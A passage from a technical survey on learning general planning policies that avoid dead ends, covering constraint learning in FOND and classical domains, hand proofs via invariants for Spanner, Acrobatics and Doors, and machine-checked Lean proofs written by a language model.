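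In Spanner, the separation condition can be impossible to meet because tests for zero cannot compare the number of spanners with the number of nuts. In the small instance, the man may arrive at the gate with two spanners, having left one behind, or with one, having left two behind. The first state is alive and the second is a dead end, but only the feature that compares two counts separates them. The constraint {b > 0} is still sound.

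Hofmann and Geffner's grammar can build counts, distances, and tests for emptiness and inclusion, but it cannot compare two counts. A long description might still separate the two states on this one instance, for example by including how far the remaining spanners are from the gate. A program that used such a description would have learned a quirk of that instance, which the preference for simple features is meant to prevent.

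### Twelve FOND domains

Hofmann and Geffner tested the method on twelve benchmark domains. In each domain, the program sorted the problems by size and learned a first policy from the smallest. It then tried the policy on the remaining problems in order until the policy failed on one. It added that problem to the training set and learned a new policy from the whole set.

The program tested a policy on a problem by running it ten times with random outcomes, and accepted it if every run reached the goal. Hofmann and Geffner note that a successful run does not show that the policy solves the problem. Ten successful runs do not show it either, because a policy that fails one run in ten on average has about a 35 percent chance of passing. A successful run may also contain a critical transition, as in Doors.

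The table gives the number of problems solved, including the training problems, and the number of constraints in the final policy.

| Domain | Problems | Solved with state constraints | State constraints | Solved with transition constraints | Transition constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobatics | 18 | 18 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Beam-walk | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Blocks, three operators | 95 | 95 | 0 | 95 | 0 |
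| Blocks, clear one block | 95 | 95 | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| Blocks, stack one pair | 190 | 190 | 0 | 190 | 0 |
| Doors | 19 | 19 | 1 | 19 | 2 |
| First-responders | 99 | 15 | 2 | 15 | 6 |
| Islands | 300 | 300 | 1 | 300 | 4 |
| Miner | 69 | 13 | 4 | 13 | 61 |
| Spiky-tireworld | 170 | 36 | 5 | 17 | 36 |
| Tireworld | 980 | 7 | 4 | 980 | 20 |
| Triangle-tireworld | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 5 |

The policies solved every problem in seven domains with state constraints and in nine with transition constraints. Both counts include Beam-walk and the three versions of Blocks, where the program learned no constraints because it found no dead ends to avoid. Success in those four domains is evidence that simple rules generalize, but not that safety does. The evidence that safety carries over comes from Acrobatics, Doors and Islands, plus Tireworld and Triangle-tireworld with transition constraints.

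In those five domains, the test problems were often much larger than the training problems. The transition constraints for Tireworld came from four training problems with at most 5 objects each, and the policy solved problems with up to 100 objects. For Triangle-tireworld, the program trained on two problems with at most 15 objects, and the largest test problem had 231.

The size of the training sets also shows how often the simplest policy was wrong. Each training problem after the first is in the set because a policy that met all the conditions on the earlier ones failed on it. In Doors, with state constraints, this happened four times before the program found a policy that passed every test. Hofmann and Geffner do not report how many of these failures came from dead ends and how many from policies that got stuck. Either way, the method's results depend on the repeated testing as well as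 on the preference for simple features.

Tireworld gives the clearest comparison between the two kinds of constraint. With state constraints, the program found no solution using features of complexity up to 15, but with transition constraints it found one using features of complexity 8 or less. The likely reason is again that distinguishing all dead ends from all alive states takes more complicated features than distinguishing dangerous steps from harmless ones.

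Transition constraints did not improve results everywhere. In Spiky-tireworld, the number of solved problems fell from 36 to 17, and the number of constraints rose from 5 to 36. The program stopped there, as in most of the failures, because the training problems had become too large for clingo. Miner took the most computation. With transition constraints, the solver used about 28 days of processor time across many threads and produced a policy with 61 constraints that solved 13 of 69 problems.

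### Learning from good and bad steps

All this computation is necessary because the theory includes every reachable state of every training problem. Bonet and Geffner's 2025 method for classical problems avoids listing these states. It starts from plans found by an ordinary planner and collects two sets of transitions. The policy must allow every transition in the good set X⁺ and none in the bad set X⁻. There are no separate constraints, so the rules themselves have to be safe.

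An algorithm called GENEX chooses the features. It treats the choice as a *hitting set problem*, in which one is given a number of sets and looks for a cheap collection of items that includes at least one item from each set. The items here are features, and there is one set for each of the following:

- each good transition: the features that change in it
- each pair of a good and a bad transition: the features that change differently in the two
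- each pair of a goal state and a non-goal state among the good transitions: the features that separate them

GENEX greedily adds the feature that hits the most remaining sets relative to its complexity, together with any further features needed to guarantee that the resulting policy cannot run forever. It does not necessarily find the simplest set of features, as the earlier learners required, but it runs in polynomial time and handles hundreds of thousands of features. By Theorem 13, if GENEX returns a set of features, the rules read off from the good transitions allow all of X⁺ and nothing in X⁻. If it fails, no policy of the required form exists whose features separate goal states from the rest.

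The next result, Theorem 14, applies to a finite class when X⁺ contains a transition from every alive state of every problem and X⁻ contains every critical transition. Every policy that GENEX can return for these sets then solves the whole class. Such a policy never enters a dead end, because X⁻ contains every transition into one. It never gets stuck in an alive state, because X⁺ contains a transition out of each one. It also never runs forever, because GENEX only returns policies whose form rules this out.

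Collecting these sets would again mean listing all the states. A second algorithm, WRAPPER, therefore adds transitions only when it needs them:

1. A planner finds a plan for each training problem. WRAPPER picks one problem and puts the steps of its plan into X⁺, leaving X⁻ empty.
2. GENEX chooses features, and WRAPPER reads off the rules.
3. WRAPPER runs the policy on the chosen problem. If the policy reaches a dead end, the last step goes into X⁻. If it gets stuck in an alive state, the planner suggests a step, which goes into X⁺. In both cases WRAPPER returns to step 2.
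4. Once the policy solves the chosen problem, WRAPPER tests it on the whole training set. If it fails on some problem, WRAPPER starts again with a different problem or, in a second strategy, with several problems together.

For example, suppose that in the small Spanner instance the planner's plan is for the man to skip the spanner at l1, take both at l2, go to the gate and tighten the nuts. These seven steps are the good transitions. Suppose also that GENEX first chooses d, n and the number m of spanners he carries. Each of the seven steps changes at least one of these, and n separates the goal from the other states.

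One of the resulting rules is {d > 0, m = 0, n > 0} ↦ {d↓}, which lets the man keep walking without a spanner. When WRAPPER runs the policy, he can reach the gate with none. WRAPPER then records his last step, from l2 to the gate, as bad. In that step d falls while m and n stay the same, as in the three good walking steps, so GENEX needs another feature to tell the bad step from the good ones. The number c of spanners on the ground where he stands is suitable, because it falls from 2 to 0 in the bad step but rises or stays the same in the good walking steps. With only this one bad transition, GENEX produces a new policy over c, d and n that is safe on this instance.

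The policy is not safe on the whole class. The good step from l1 to l2, in which c rises from 1 to 2, produces a rule that lets the man leave spanners behind whenever there are more at the next location. On a path with two spanners at l1, three at l2 and five nuts at the gate, he may leave the first two and end up with too few. WRAPPER detects this only if the training set contains a problem like this.

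In Bonet and Geffner's experiment, the Spanner training set had 270 problems. The first plan WRAPPER tried did not produce a policy that solved them all, but the second did. The run took three and a half minutes, most of which went into testing.

WRAPPER can also loosen the rules before testing them, by dropping conditions or letting more features change. This helps a policy cover states that the plans never visited, but it may also allow new critical transitions. WRAPPER checks only that the loosened rules still exclude the bad transitions it has already recorded, and relies on the tests to find any others.

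### When the planner decides what is dead

Hofmann and Geffner's program computes the dead ends exactly, but WRAPPER treats a state as a dead end if its planner finds no plan from it, and planners can miss plans that exist. SIW, the planner that Bonet and Geffner used in most domains, can solve Spanner problems only if they have a single nut. With SIW, WRAPPER would have treated the initial state of a solvable two-nut problem as a dead end, so they used a different planner for Spanner.

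The planner can err only by missing a plan that exists, since any plan it finds proves that the state is alive. When it misses one, WRAPPER adds a harmless step to X⁻ and the policy becomes stricter than necessary. A weak planner may therefore prevent the program from finding a policy, but it cannot make WRAPPER accept a dead end that WRAPPER has checked. WRAPPER can still miss dead ends on problems outside its training set.

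### Thirty-four classical domains

Bonet and Geffner tried the method on 34 domains and obtained a policy that solved the whole training set in 20 of them. In 14 of the 20, the final policy came from a single plan, sometimes with a few extra transitions. The largest feature pool had more than 260,000 features, compared with about 2,000 in the earlier work they cite, and some training problems had millions of reachable states.

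Of the 14 failures, three ran out of time after 12 hours. In the other 11, the plan contained a good transition that changed no feature in the pool, so GENEX could not describe it. Bonet and Geffner think that in most of these domains longer features of the same kind would not help, because the grammar cannot express what the policy needs.

Few of the domains were a test of safety. Among the 20 successes, only four ended with anything in X⁻:

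| Domain | Training problems | Good transitions | Bad transitions | Features | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner, one nut | 90 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Spanner | 270 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Barman, one cocktail and one shot | 90 | 32 | 2 | 11 | 22 |
| Sokoban, one stone on a 7×7 grid | 8 | 94 | 4 | 15 | 50 |

Both versions of Spanner turned out as one would hope, since a single bad transition was enough. The opposite happened in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes stones to target squares. The program needed 309 calls to GENEX and almost eight hours to find a policy for eight problems, and Bonet and Geffner describe that policy, which has 50 rules, as highly overfit. Four of the 14 failures also had bad transitions in their last round, and one of them, the card game Freecell, had 19.

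Bonet and Geffner then tested policies for 14 of the solved domains on much larger problems. They learned the Blocksworld policy, for example, from problems with 10 blocks and tested it on problems with up to 45. In ten domains, the policy solved every problem by itself. In three more, it needed a short search to get past some states. In Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches, the policy solved only 41.7 percent of the problems even with the search.

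These are good results for generalization, but the 14 domains include none of the four with bad transitions. The published tests on larger problems therefore include no policy that learned to avoid dead ends from examples of them. The evidence for Spanner is that the policy solved all 270 training problems, most of which contributed no transitions to its final round of learning.

### Work from 2026

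One line of recent work tackles larger problems and relies on tests alone. In *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies*, Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026) train neural networks to choose the next state. Before each choice, a short search looks several steps ahead and keeps a state only if it makes some atom true for the first time in that search. The network then scores the states the search found, and the agent can jump to any of them.

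In very large problems even this search becomes slow, because the number of atoms can grow with the square of the number of objects or faster. Aichmüller and colleagues speed it up by ignoring the identity of all but one of the objects in an atom when they check whether the atom is new, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of objects. They report that their policies outperform earlier methods, including LAMA, a strong classical planner, on benchmarks that include problems as large as a Blocksworld with 488 blocks.

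These policies have no rules or constraints to read. Whether the agent avoids a dead end depends on the scores the network gives to the states the agent could move to next. Aichmüller and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off, describing symbolic methods as transparent and potentially open to guarantees of correctness, but hard to scale.

*Learning General Policies for Partially Observable Deterministic (POD) Planning* (Kalra, 2026), a master's thesis that Hofmann supervised, extends enforced safety to problems in which every action has one result but the agent cannot see the whole state. In the Wumpus world, for example, an agent looks for gold on a grid where a monster hides. The agent does not know where the monster is, but can smell it from the neighbouring squares.

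Kalra translates such a problem into a FOND problem whose states describe what the agent knows. An action has several possible outcomes when the agent may sense different things after it. Hofmann and Geffner's learning method works unchanged on the translated problems, where a dead end is a state of knowledge from which no policy is guaranteed to reach the goal. Kalra describes the learned policies as compact and as generalizing to a certain extent.

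The thesis also claims that these policies are *strong*, meaning they reach the goal in every run, even without a fairness assumption. Kalra argues informally that sensing only adds to what the agent knows about an unchanging world, so it cannot put the agent in a loop.

On the training problems, a run can never return to an earlier state, provided that the hidden facts do not change. If it did, the agent would know exactly what it knew before, so it could not have learned anything on the way. In Kalra's translation, an action has only one outcome if sensing can add nothing. Each action in the loop therefore had only one possible outcome, and the policy allows such an action only if that outcome follows a rule. By the conditions on V, each of these steps brings the agent closer to the goal, so they cannot form a loop.

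The safety of these policies depends on which hidden configurations Kalra lists by hand for each training problem. If the agent smells the monster on its first square, it may have no move that is certain to be safe. A problem that allows for this has no solution, because a policy would have to succeed wherever the monster is. Kalra therefore leaves out the configurations that would make the problem unsolvable, which also keeps the number of states manageable. The program labels states as alive or dead on the assumption that the monster is in one of the listed places, and the learned policy is safe on the training problems only under the same assumption.

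## The case for readable rules proved by hand

Testing can't show that a policy is correct for an infinite class of problems, because some problems always remain untested. But a person can reason about the whole class if the policy is short enough to read. Hofmann and Geffner accept that their learning method does not guarantee a correct policy, but they point out that its policies are transparent, so each one can be analysed and proved correct. On this view, the learning method only has to supply a good candidate, because the proof provides the guarantee.

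Francès, Bonet and Geffner (2021) had already taken this approach for classical problems in *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision*. They learned policies for nine domains and gave correctness proofs in an appendix. Drexler, Seipp and Geffner (2022) proved similar results for *sketches* in *Learning Sketches for Decomposing Planning Problems into Subproblems of Bounded Width*. A sketch consists of rules of the same form C ↦ E, but the change in E may take several actions, which a short search must find. None of their learned sketches has more than four features or five rules.

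### An invariant for the man with the spanners

To prove that a policy is safe for a class, one can look for a property of states that meets three conditions:

1. It holds in the initial state of every problem in the class.
2. If it holds in a state, it still holds after any step the policy allows from there. In a FOND problem, this must be true for every possible outcome of an allowed action.
3. It does not hold in any dead end.

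A property that meets the first two conditions is an *inductive invariant* of the policy. By induction, it holds in every state on every policy trajectory. By the third condition, none of those states is a dead end, so the policy never makes a critical transition. The conditions do not depend on the length of a run or the size of a problem, so a finite argument can cover infinitely many executions.

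For Spanner, a suitable property is u ≥ n, where n is the number of loose nuts and u is the number of usable spanners that the man is carrying or that are at his location or further along the path.

The first condition holds because every spanner is ahead of him at the start, and the class guarantees at least as many usable spanners as loose nuts. The third holds because a man with u ≥ n can pick up every spanner he comes to, arrive at the gate with all u of them and tighten all n nuts. For the second condition, each of the three rules needs checking:

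- **{c > 0} ↦ {c↓}.** The step lowers c and leaves d and n unchanged. Walking would lower d, and tightening would lower n, so he must be picking up a spanner. The spanner moves from the ground to his hands, and neither u nor n changes.
- **{c = 0, d > 0} ↦ {d↓, c?}.** Only walking lowers d. Since c is 0 before the step, he leaves no usable spanner behind, and again neither u nor n changes.
- **{c = 0, d = 0, n > 0} ↦ {n↓}.** Only tightening lowers n. It uses up one spanner and one loose nut, so u and n both fall by one.

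In every case u ≥ n still holds after the step, so the policy is safe on every problem in the class.

The following table compares two runs on the small instance, which has one spanner at l1, two at l2 and two nuts. In the first run the man obeys the rules, and in the second he walks past both spanners at l2. Each entry gives u and then n.

| Step | Obeying the rules | Leaving two spanners behind |
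|---|---|---|
| start in the shed | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| walk to l1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| pick up the spanner at l1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| walk to l2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| pick up both spanners at l2 | 3, 2 | (skipped) |
| walk to the gate | 3, 2 | 1, 2 |
| tighten a nut | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |
| tighten the other nut | 1, 0 | impossible |

In the second run, the invariant fails when he walks to the gate, a step that none of the rules allows.

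The rules could not test u ≥ n themselves, but the proof can still use it because an invariant can be stated with any mathematics.

On the original class, the three rules also preserve the property that no usable spanner lies behind the man. Together with the guarantee of enough spanners, this property gives another proof of safety. But the closed class includes problems that start after he has left a spare spanner behind, so the property can fail in the initial state. The inequality u ≥ n still works there, because every problem in the closed class starts from a solvable state.

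The same inequality proves a quite different policy safe. Francès and colleagues learned one for Spanner from three small instances, with n and two other features: h, the number of objects the man is not holding, and e, which is true if there is no spanner or nut at his location. Written out separately, its rules are:

- {n > 0, h > 0, e} ↦ {e?}
- {n > 0, h > 0, ¬e} ↦ {h↓, e?}
- {n > 0, h > 0, ¬e} ↦ {n↓}

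Walking changes neither n nor h, so only the first rule can allow it, and that rule requires an empty location. The man therefore never walks away from a spanner. The second rule has him pick up a spanner, and the third has him tighten a nut. These steps affect u and n as before.

### From safe to correct

A safe policy may still fail to reach the goal. To prove that a policy solves a problem, Hofmann and Geffner adapt a method from earlier work that checks three properties:

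- The policy is *dead-end-free*: none of its trajectories visits a dead end.
- It is *complete*: it offers an applicable action in every alive state. (Goal states need no action.)
- It is *descending*: there is a function γ from states to an ordered set such that, for every alive state and every action the policy allows there, at least one outcome has a smaller γ.

By their Theorem 5, a policy with all three properties solves the problem. Proving the properties for an arbitrary problem in a class therefore shows that the policy solves every problem in the class.

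The third property requires only one outcome to be smaller, because an unlucky outcome may set the agent back. Fairness then rules out an endless run by the argument for Theorem 2, with γ in place of the remaining length.

γ is usually a list of numbers compared in dictionary order, so the first entry that differs determines which list is smaller. For the three Spanner rules, ⟨d, c, n⟩ works. Walking lowers d, picking up a spanner lowers c without changing d, and tightening lowers n without changing d or c.

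The Spanner policy is also complete. In an alive state that is not a goal, the man can pick up a spanner if there is one where he stands. If there is none and he is not yet at the gate, he can walk on. If he is at the gate with nothing on the ground, he is holding a usable spanner because u ≥ n > 0, so he can tighten a nut. The three rules therefore solve every problem in the class.

### The acrobat

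The learned policy for Acrobatics has three features: d is the distance to the goal at the far end of the beam, U is true if the acrobat is on the beam, and B is true if her leg is broken. It has three rules and one state constraint:

- {U, d > 0, ¬B} ↦ {d↓}
- {¬B, ¬U} ↦ {U}
- {¬B, ¬U} ↦ {d↑}
- Constraint: {B, ¬U}

The first rule moves her forward along the beam. The other two apply when she is on the ground, where she either climbs the ladder or walks towards it, away from the goal.

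Hofmann and Geffner first identify the dead ends. The acrobat can break her leg only by falling during a jump, and she then lies on the ground and cannot move. With an intact leg she can always return to the ladder and try again, so there are no other dead ends. The constraint matches all of them and is therefore sound, so by Fact 2 the filtered policy is safe. As before, the filter blocks jumping, which may break her leg, and allows walking, which can at worst drop her to the ground unhurt.

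Next comes completeness. In any alive state short of the goal her leg is intact, which leaves three cases:

- On the ground at the ladder, she can climb up, which makes U true and leaves d unchanged.
- Elsewhere on the ground, she can walk back, which raises d.
- On the beam, d is above zero because she is not yet at the goal, so she can walk forward. Staying on the beam fits the first rule, and neither outcome matches the constraint.

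For the last property, Hofmann and Geffner use the tuple ⟨1 − U, −(1 − U)d, d⟩, where U counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. On the beam the tuple is ⟨0, 0, d⟩, and on the ground it is ⟨1, −d, d⟩. The second entry has a minus sign because getting further from the goal counts as progress while she is on the ground.

Suppose the ladder is three segments from the goal and that a fall drops her straight down. One possible run begins like this:

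| Step | d | On the beam? | Tuple | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start at the ladder | 3 | no | ⟨1, −3, 3⟩ | |
| climb up | 3 | yes | ⟨0, 0, 3⟩ | smaller |
| walk forward | 2 | yes | ⟨0, 0, 2⟩ | smaller |
| try to walk forward and fall | 2 | no | ⟨1, −2, 2⟩ | larger |
| walk back | 3 | no | ⟨1, −3, 3⟩ | smaller |
| climb up | 3 | yes | ⟨0, 0, 3⟩ | smaller |

The fall makes the tuple larger, but the definition requires only that the same action could have made it smaller, as it would have if the acrobat had stayed on the beam. By Theorem 5, the policy solves every solvable Acrobatics problem, for any beam length.

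### The player and the doors

The proof for Doors is shorter because the player can neither go back nor put down the key. Hofmann and Geffner conclude that no run visits the same state twice, so every run is finite and they need no tuple. They still have to show that the player never enters a dead end and never gets stuck.

The four features are G (in the final room), S (in the first room), K (has the key) and F (in the second-last room with the last door open). The proof identifies the dead ends as the states that match {¬F, ¬S, ¬K} and gives this as the policy's only constraint. The constraint listed with the policy also contains ¬G, which is necessary because a player who goes through the open last door without the key reaches a goal state that matches the shorter version. The argument is sound once ¬G is restored.

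The argument that he never gets stuck has a more serious gap. Hofmann and Geffner claim that the rules cover every combination of S, K and F except the forbidden one. For a player who has left the first room, however, the printed rules have only two conditions:

- {¬G, ¬S, K, ¬F}
- {¬G, ¬S, ¬K, F}

Neither covers a player who has the key and finds the last door open. The policy can lead him there, since one of the effects listed for the first condition makes F true. Under the printed rules he would then be stuck.

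This is probably a misprint. The learning program requires a good transition from every alive state in its training problems, so the learned policy should have had a rule for this case. Removing ¬K from the second condition covers it, because the player can walk through the open door with or without the key. The missing rule does not affect safety, because a player who stops in front of an open door is still in an alive state.

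### Sandwiches and subgoals

Drexler and colleagues prove properties of learned sketches for Gripper, Blocks-on, Childsnack and Miconic. Childsnack is the most interesting of these for safety. In it, a kitchen makes sandwiches for children, some of whom need gluten-free ones. If the kitchen uses up the gluten-free ingredients on ordinary sandwiches, an allergic child may go unserved, and the problem then has no solution.

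The learned sketch has five rules, which amount to the following subgoals:

- make a gluten-free sandwich
- move a sandwich out of the kitchen
- serve an allergic child
- make any sandwich, if no allergic child is still waiting
- serve any child, if no allergic child is still waiting

Drexler and colleagues prove that this sketch is acyclic and has *width* 1, so a search that takes little computation can reach each subgoal. Their definition of width also requires that the nearest states satisfying a rule include no dead ends, so the proof also covers safety. It doesn't need to check the states on the way to a subgoal. In a classical problem, no path leads from a dead end to an alive state, so if the agent arrives in an alive state, every state on the way was alive too.

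A sketch rule may still match dead ends that are farther away than the nearest subgoal. A proof about a sketch therefore has to cover distances as well as the effects of single actions.

### What the form of the rules can show

Some of this work can be left to a program that knows nothing about the domain. A number that a policy lowers infinitely often but raises only finitely often would eventually fall below zero, which is impossible for a count. An algorithm called SIEVE, which Bonet and Geffner credit to Srivastava and colleagues, uses this fact to check whether a policy can run forever:

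1. Draw a graph with one node for each combination of feature values, recording only whether a number is zero or above zero. Draw an arrow for each change that a rule allows.
2. In a part of the graph where the arrows form loops, look for a number that some arrows lower and none raise.
3. Delete the arrows that lower it, since no run can use them forever.
4. Repeat until no loops remain or no such number can be found.

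If no loops remain, the policy terminates on every instance of every domain in which its features make sense. For the Spanner rules, SIEVE can first delete the arrows for the second rule, because they lower d and nothing raises it. It can then delete the arrows for the first rule, because they lower c and only the second rule could raise it. Finally, it can delete the arrows for the third rule, because they lower n and nothing raises it, which leaves no arrows in the graph.

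The graph doubles in size with each additional feature. Three features give 8 nodes, and the 15 features of the learned Sokoban policy give 32,768. Bonet and Geffner therefore use a somewhat stricter test that takes polynomial time. A policy is *stratified* if every rule forces some feature to change and the features can be arranged in layers as follows:

- A feature is in the bottom layer if no rule raises it or no rule lowers it.
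- A feature f can go in a higher layer if there is a feature g in a lower layer such that the rules that leave g unchanged never both raise and lower f. This has to hold separately for the rules that can apply when g is zero and for those that can apply when g is above zero.

The features d and n are in the bottom layer for Spanner because no rule raises either of them. The second rule may raise or lower c, but it always changes d. The rules that leave d unchanged can only lower c, so c goes in the second layer and the policy is stratified.

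By contrast, the Spanner policy of Francès and colleagues is not stratified. Its rule for walking has only the effect {e?}, which does not force anything to change. They acknowledge that if the domain had an action that did nothing, the rule would allow it, and the man could stay where he was forever. Adding d to the features and d↓ to the rule's effect makes the policy stratified without changing how the man behaves.

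No comparable test exists for safety, because safety also depends on what the actions do. Suppose the Spanner domain had one more action, which lets the man kick a spanner off the path. It lowers c and leaves d and n unchanged, so the first rule allows it. The rules have not changed, so the policy is still stratified and still terminates. But u now falls while n does not, so the proof of safety fails at the first rule.

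*Feature-based Generalized Policies and Guarantees* (Bonet, 2022) draws the same contrast between termination and "soundness", which here means that the policy allows some step in every reachable non-goal state. (This third use of the word is unrelated to sound constraints.) For example, a Blocksworld rule may require the gripper to pick up a block from above x. Such a step exists only if the tower above x ends in a clear block, which is true in any sensible state but does not follow from the rule.

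Bonet describes a way to automate part of the proof. For each rule, a program derives a formula. Whenever the formula and the rule's condition both hold, some action has the required effect. An acyclic policy solves an instance if each rule's formula holds in every reachable state that satisfies the rule's condition. Someone still has to check that the formulas hold in those states, and Bonet lists reducing this check to the initial state as an open challenge.

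In Spanner this check would fail if "reachable" has its usual meaning, because the man can reach the gate without a spanner by ignoring the policy. The third rule's condition holds there, but he cannot tighten a nut. The invariant u ≥ n rules out such states under the policy. Finding this invariant took some knowledge of spanners and one-way paths.

### How far proofs by hand can go

The most practical objection to these proofs is that they take expert labour. Hofmann and Geffner give proofs for four of their twelve domains: Acrobatics, Doors, Blocks with three operators, and Islands. The Islands proof has a proviso about the bridge. All four policies come from the version of the method that learns state constraints rather than transition constraints, although the Blocks policy needed none. For Tireworld and Triangle-tireworld, where transition constraints worked much better, the policies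 have been tested but not proved correct. A proof for Tireworld would have to deal with 20 constraints, and one for Miner with 61.

Each proof also needs an idea. The Blocks domain has no dead ends, but Hofmann and Geffner still had to find a tuple that gets smaller in at least one possible outcome of every step. They use ⟨m × k, w, k⟩, where m is the number of misplaced blocks, k is the number of stacked blocks, and w is the number of blocks that belong above a currently clear block. While some block is misplaced, the policy unstacks blocks, so k falls, m does not rise, and the product gets smaller. Once no block is misplaced, the product stays at zero, and each step either lowers w or leaves w unchanged and lowers k. Finding such a tuple is harder than following the argument once it is written down. For Islands, the tuple even has to include the number of monkeys on the bridge, which is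 not one of the learned features.

In return, one proof covers every problem in the class, however large. A failed attempt can also show the prover what to repair. If the rule for walking lacks the condition c = 0, the proof fails at the case where the man leaves spanners behind.

People also make mistakes in proofs. Besides the two slips in the Doors proof and the misworded definition of T-safety, there is an error in the paper by Francès and colleagues. Their paragraph on Spanner ends by claiming that the policy is provably correct on "all Miconic instances", but Miconic is the elevator domain they discuss next. These errors are harmless or easy to repair, and readers can find them because the policies are only a few lines long. But the Doors proof claims to cover every case and still did not catch the missing rule, which is a good reason to have a machine check the cases, for example with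 a proof assistant such as Lean.

The method also covers few domains. Bonet and Geffner found no policy for 14 of their 34 domains, mostly because the feature grammar could not express what was needed. Drexler and colleagues name a more basic limit, that their method does not apply to intractable domains. This limit also applies to neural networks, because any policy that chooses each step quickly and reaches the goal in a moderate number of steps is in effect a fast algorithm for the class, and an intractable class has no such algorithm.

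Short policies can be very effective where they exist. Drexler and colleagues' sketches for Spanner solved all 30 large test problems in at most four seconds each, while two strong general planners, LAMA and Dual-BFWS, solved none within the limits of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory.

The hardest objection to answer is that the method is of little use for neural networks. Hofmann and Geffner acknowledge that deep learning scales better and does not need a pool of features. The proof of the second condition goes through the policy's rules one by one, and a network has no such rules.

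A person can still prove that a readable constraint around a network is sound. Fact 2 holds however the next step is chosen from those that pass the filter, so a sound constraint makes any network behind it safe. In Spanner, the transition constraint {c > 0} ↦ {d↓, c?} also ensures that the network reaches the goal, provided it always chooses a step the filter allows. Every alive state short of the goal has such a step, and each one uses up a link, a spanner on the ground or a loose nut. In a domain where the agent can return to earlier states, the same kind of constraint would keep the network out of dead ends, but the network might never reach the goal.

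## The case for proofs checked by machine

Omitting a rule, as the Doors proof did, is an easy mistake to make in a proof with many similar cases. A *proof assistant* is a program that catches such mistakes. People write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and the program accepts a proof only if every step follows. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a small program called the *kernel* does the final check. Anyone who trusts the kernel and Lean's few standard axioms can rely on an accepted proof without reading it or knowing who wrote it.

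Machine checking is useful when a language model writes the proof, since a model's claim that its proof is correct is not good evidence. In *GenePlan*, Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026) have a language model write Python programs that each produce plans for a whole domain, and they keep the programs that produce the shortest plans for the training problems. A validator checks every plan, but this doesn't establish what the program does on other problems. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) have the model write the program in Lean, together with a proof that it solves every problem in the class. The case for machine checking is that a claim about infinitely many problems should rest on a proof that a small trusted program has checked.

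### Translating a domain into Lean

Stein and colleagues convert the PDDL code of a domain into Lean definitions with a Python program that uses no language model. Objects become natural numbers, and each predicate becomes a function from objects to true or false. If the man is object 0 and the shed is object 7, the atom "the man is in the shed" becomes at(0, 7) = true. Predicates that no action can change, such as the links between locations, go into a fixed part of the state.

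Each action schema becomes two functions, one for the condition under which the action is applicable and one for the resulting state. For walking, the condition includes that the man is at the first location and that a link runs from there to the second. The new state differs from the old one only in the man's location.

Two further functions deal with whole plans, which are lists of actions:

- ValidPlan is true of a plan in a state if the first action is applicable there and the rest of the plan is valid in the state that follows. The empty plan is always valid.
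- runPlan computes the state at the end of the plan.

Correctness requires that a plan reach the goal under runPlan and also satisfy ValidPlan, because runPlan applies an action whether or not its condition holds. For example, a plan that tightens both nuts while the man is still in the shed reaches the goal under runPlan but does not satisfy ValidPlan.

Stein and colleagues argue that the translation preserves the meaning of the PDDL code, so a Lean plan that solves the translated problem also solves the original one. Lean checks neither this argument nor the Python converter, and a bug in the converter could lead to a correct theorem about the wrong domain.

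### The theorem and the Spanner program

The generalized plan is a Lean function called solve, which takes an initial state s and a goal g and returns a plan. The theorem to prove is this:

For all s and g, if ValidInit(s) and ValidGoal(s, g) hold, then the plan solve(s, g) is valid in s, and the state runPlan(solve(s, g), s) satisfies g.

A person defines the class of problems by writing two conditions, ValidInit and ValidGoal. Stein and colleagues call a program "complete" if it solves every instance in the class. The theorem covers infinitely many problems, just as a theorem about all natural numbers covers infinitely many numbers.

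The program that the language model wrote for Spanner works as follows:

1. Pick up every usable spanner at the man's location.
2. If a link leads onwards, walk along it and go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, go through the nuts. For each loose one, find a usable spanner in the man's hands and tighten the nut with it.

On the small instance with three spanners and two nuts, the program returns a plan of eight actions, one of the 24 trajectories that the three Spanner rules allow. The rules don't specify the order of the spanners, but the program sets it from the order in which the objects are listed.

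A proof about this program has to deal with details that a person would skip. Lean can only reason in this way about functions that terminate on every input, and step 2 would loop forever if the links formed a cycle. The program therefore keeps a counter that starts at the number of objects and falls by one with each walk. The proof must also show that the counter never stops the man early, which is true because the path has fewer links than the problem has objects.

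The proof must also show that the man has enough spanners for step 3. If he ran out, the program would skip the remaining nuts and return a plan that is valid but does not reach the goal. This part corresponds to the inequality u ≥ n in the proof by hand.

### How the language model writes the proof

The model, GPT-5.6-Sol, receives a strategy for the domain in pseudocode and turns it into the function solve. The strategy comes from an earlier project, and Stein and colleagues checked it and corrected it where necessary. Lean must accept the code, and a validator must accept the resulting plans for six small problems. If either step fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to four times.

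For the proof, the model also receives two sets of *lemmas*, or auxiliary statements. A program generates the first set from the PDDL code. These lemmas state what each action changes and what it leaves alone, for instance that walking never changes what the man carries. The second set, which the model proves beforehand, shows that every action taken in a valid state leads to a valid state. A valid state must satisfy, among other things, invariants that a person has written down, such as that every nut is either loose or tightened.

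Every action possible in the domain must preserve the supplied invariants. The inequality u ≥ n is not one of them, because the man can break it by walking away from a spanner. It holds only while he follows the program, so the model has to work out that part of the argument itself.

In the *basic* procedure, the model writes the whole proof at once. If Lean reports an error, the model sees the message and writes the whole proof again, up to six times. For six of the thirteen domains, it replied at the first attempt that the proof was too complex to give in one piece. Stein and colleagues then used an *iterative* procedure:

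1. The model writes a sketch that states all the lemmas it expects to need. It may leave some of them unproved for the time being.
2. A program adds the parts of the sketch to the code one at a time, and Lean checks the code after each addition.
3. If Lean rejects a part, the model revises that part and may insert further lemmas. Everything that Lean has already accepted stays as it is.
4. The model proves the remaining lemmas in later rounds. The proof counts only when it depends on no unproved lemma.

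The procedure gives up if the same part fails six times in a row.

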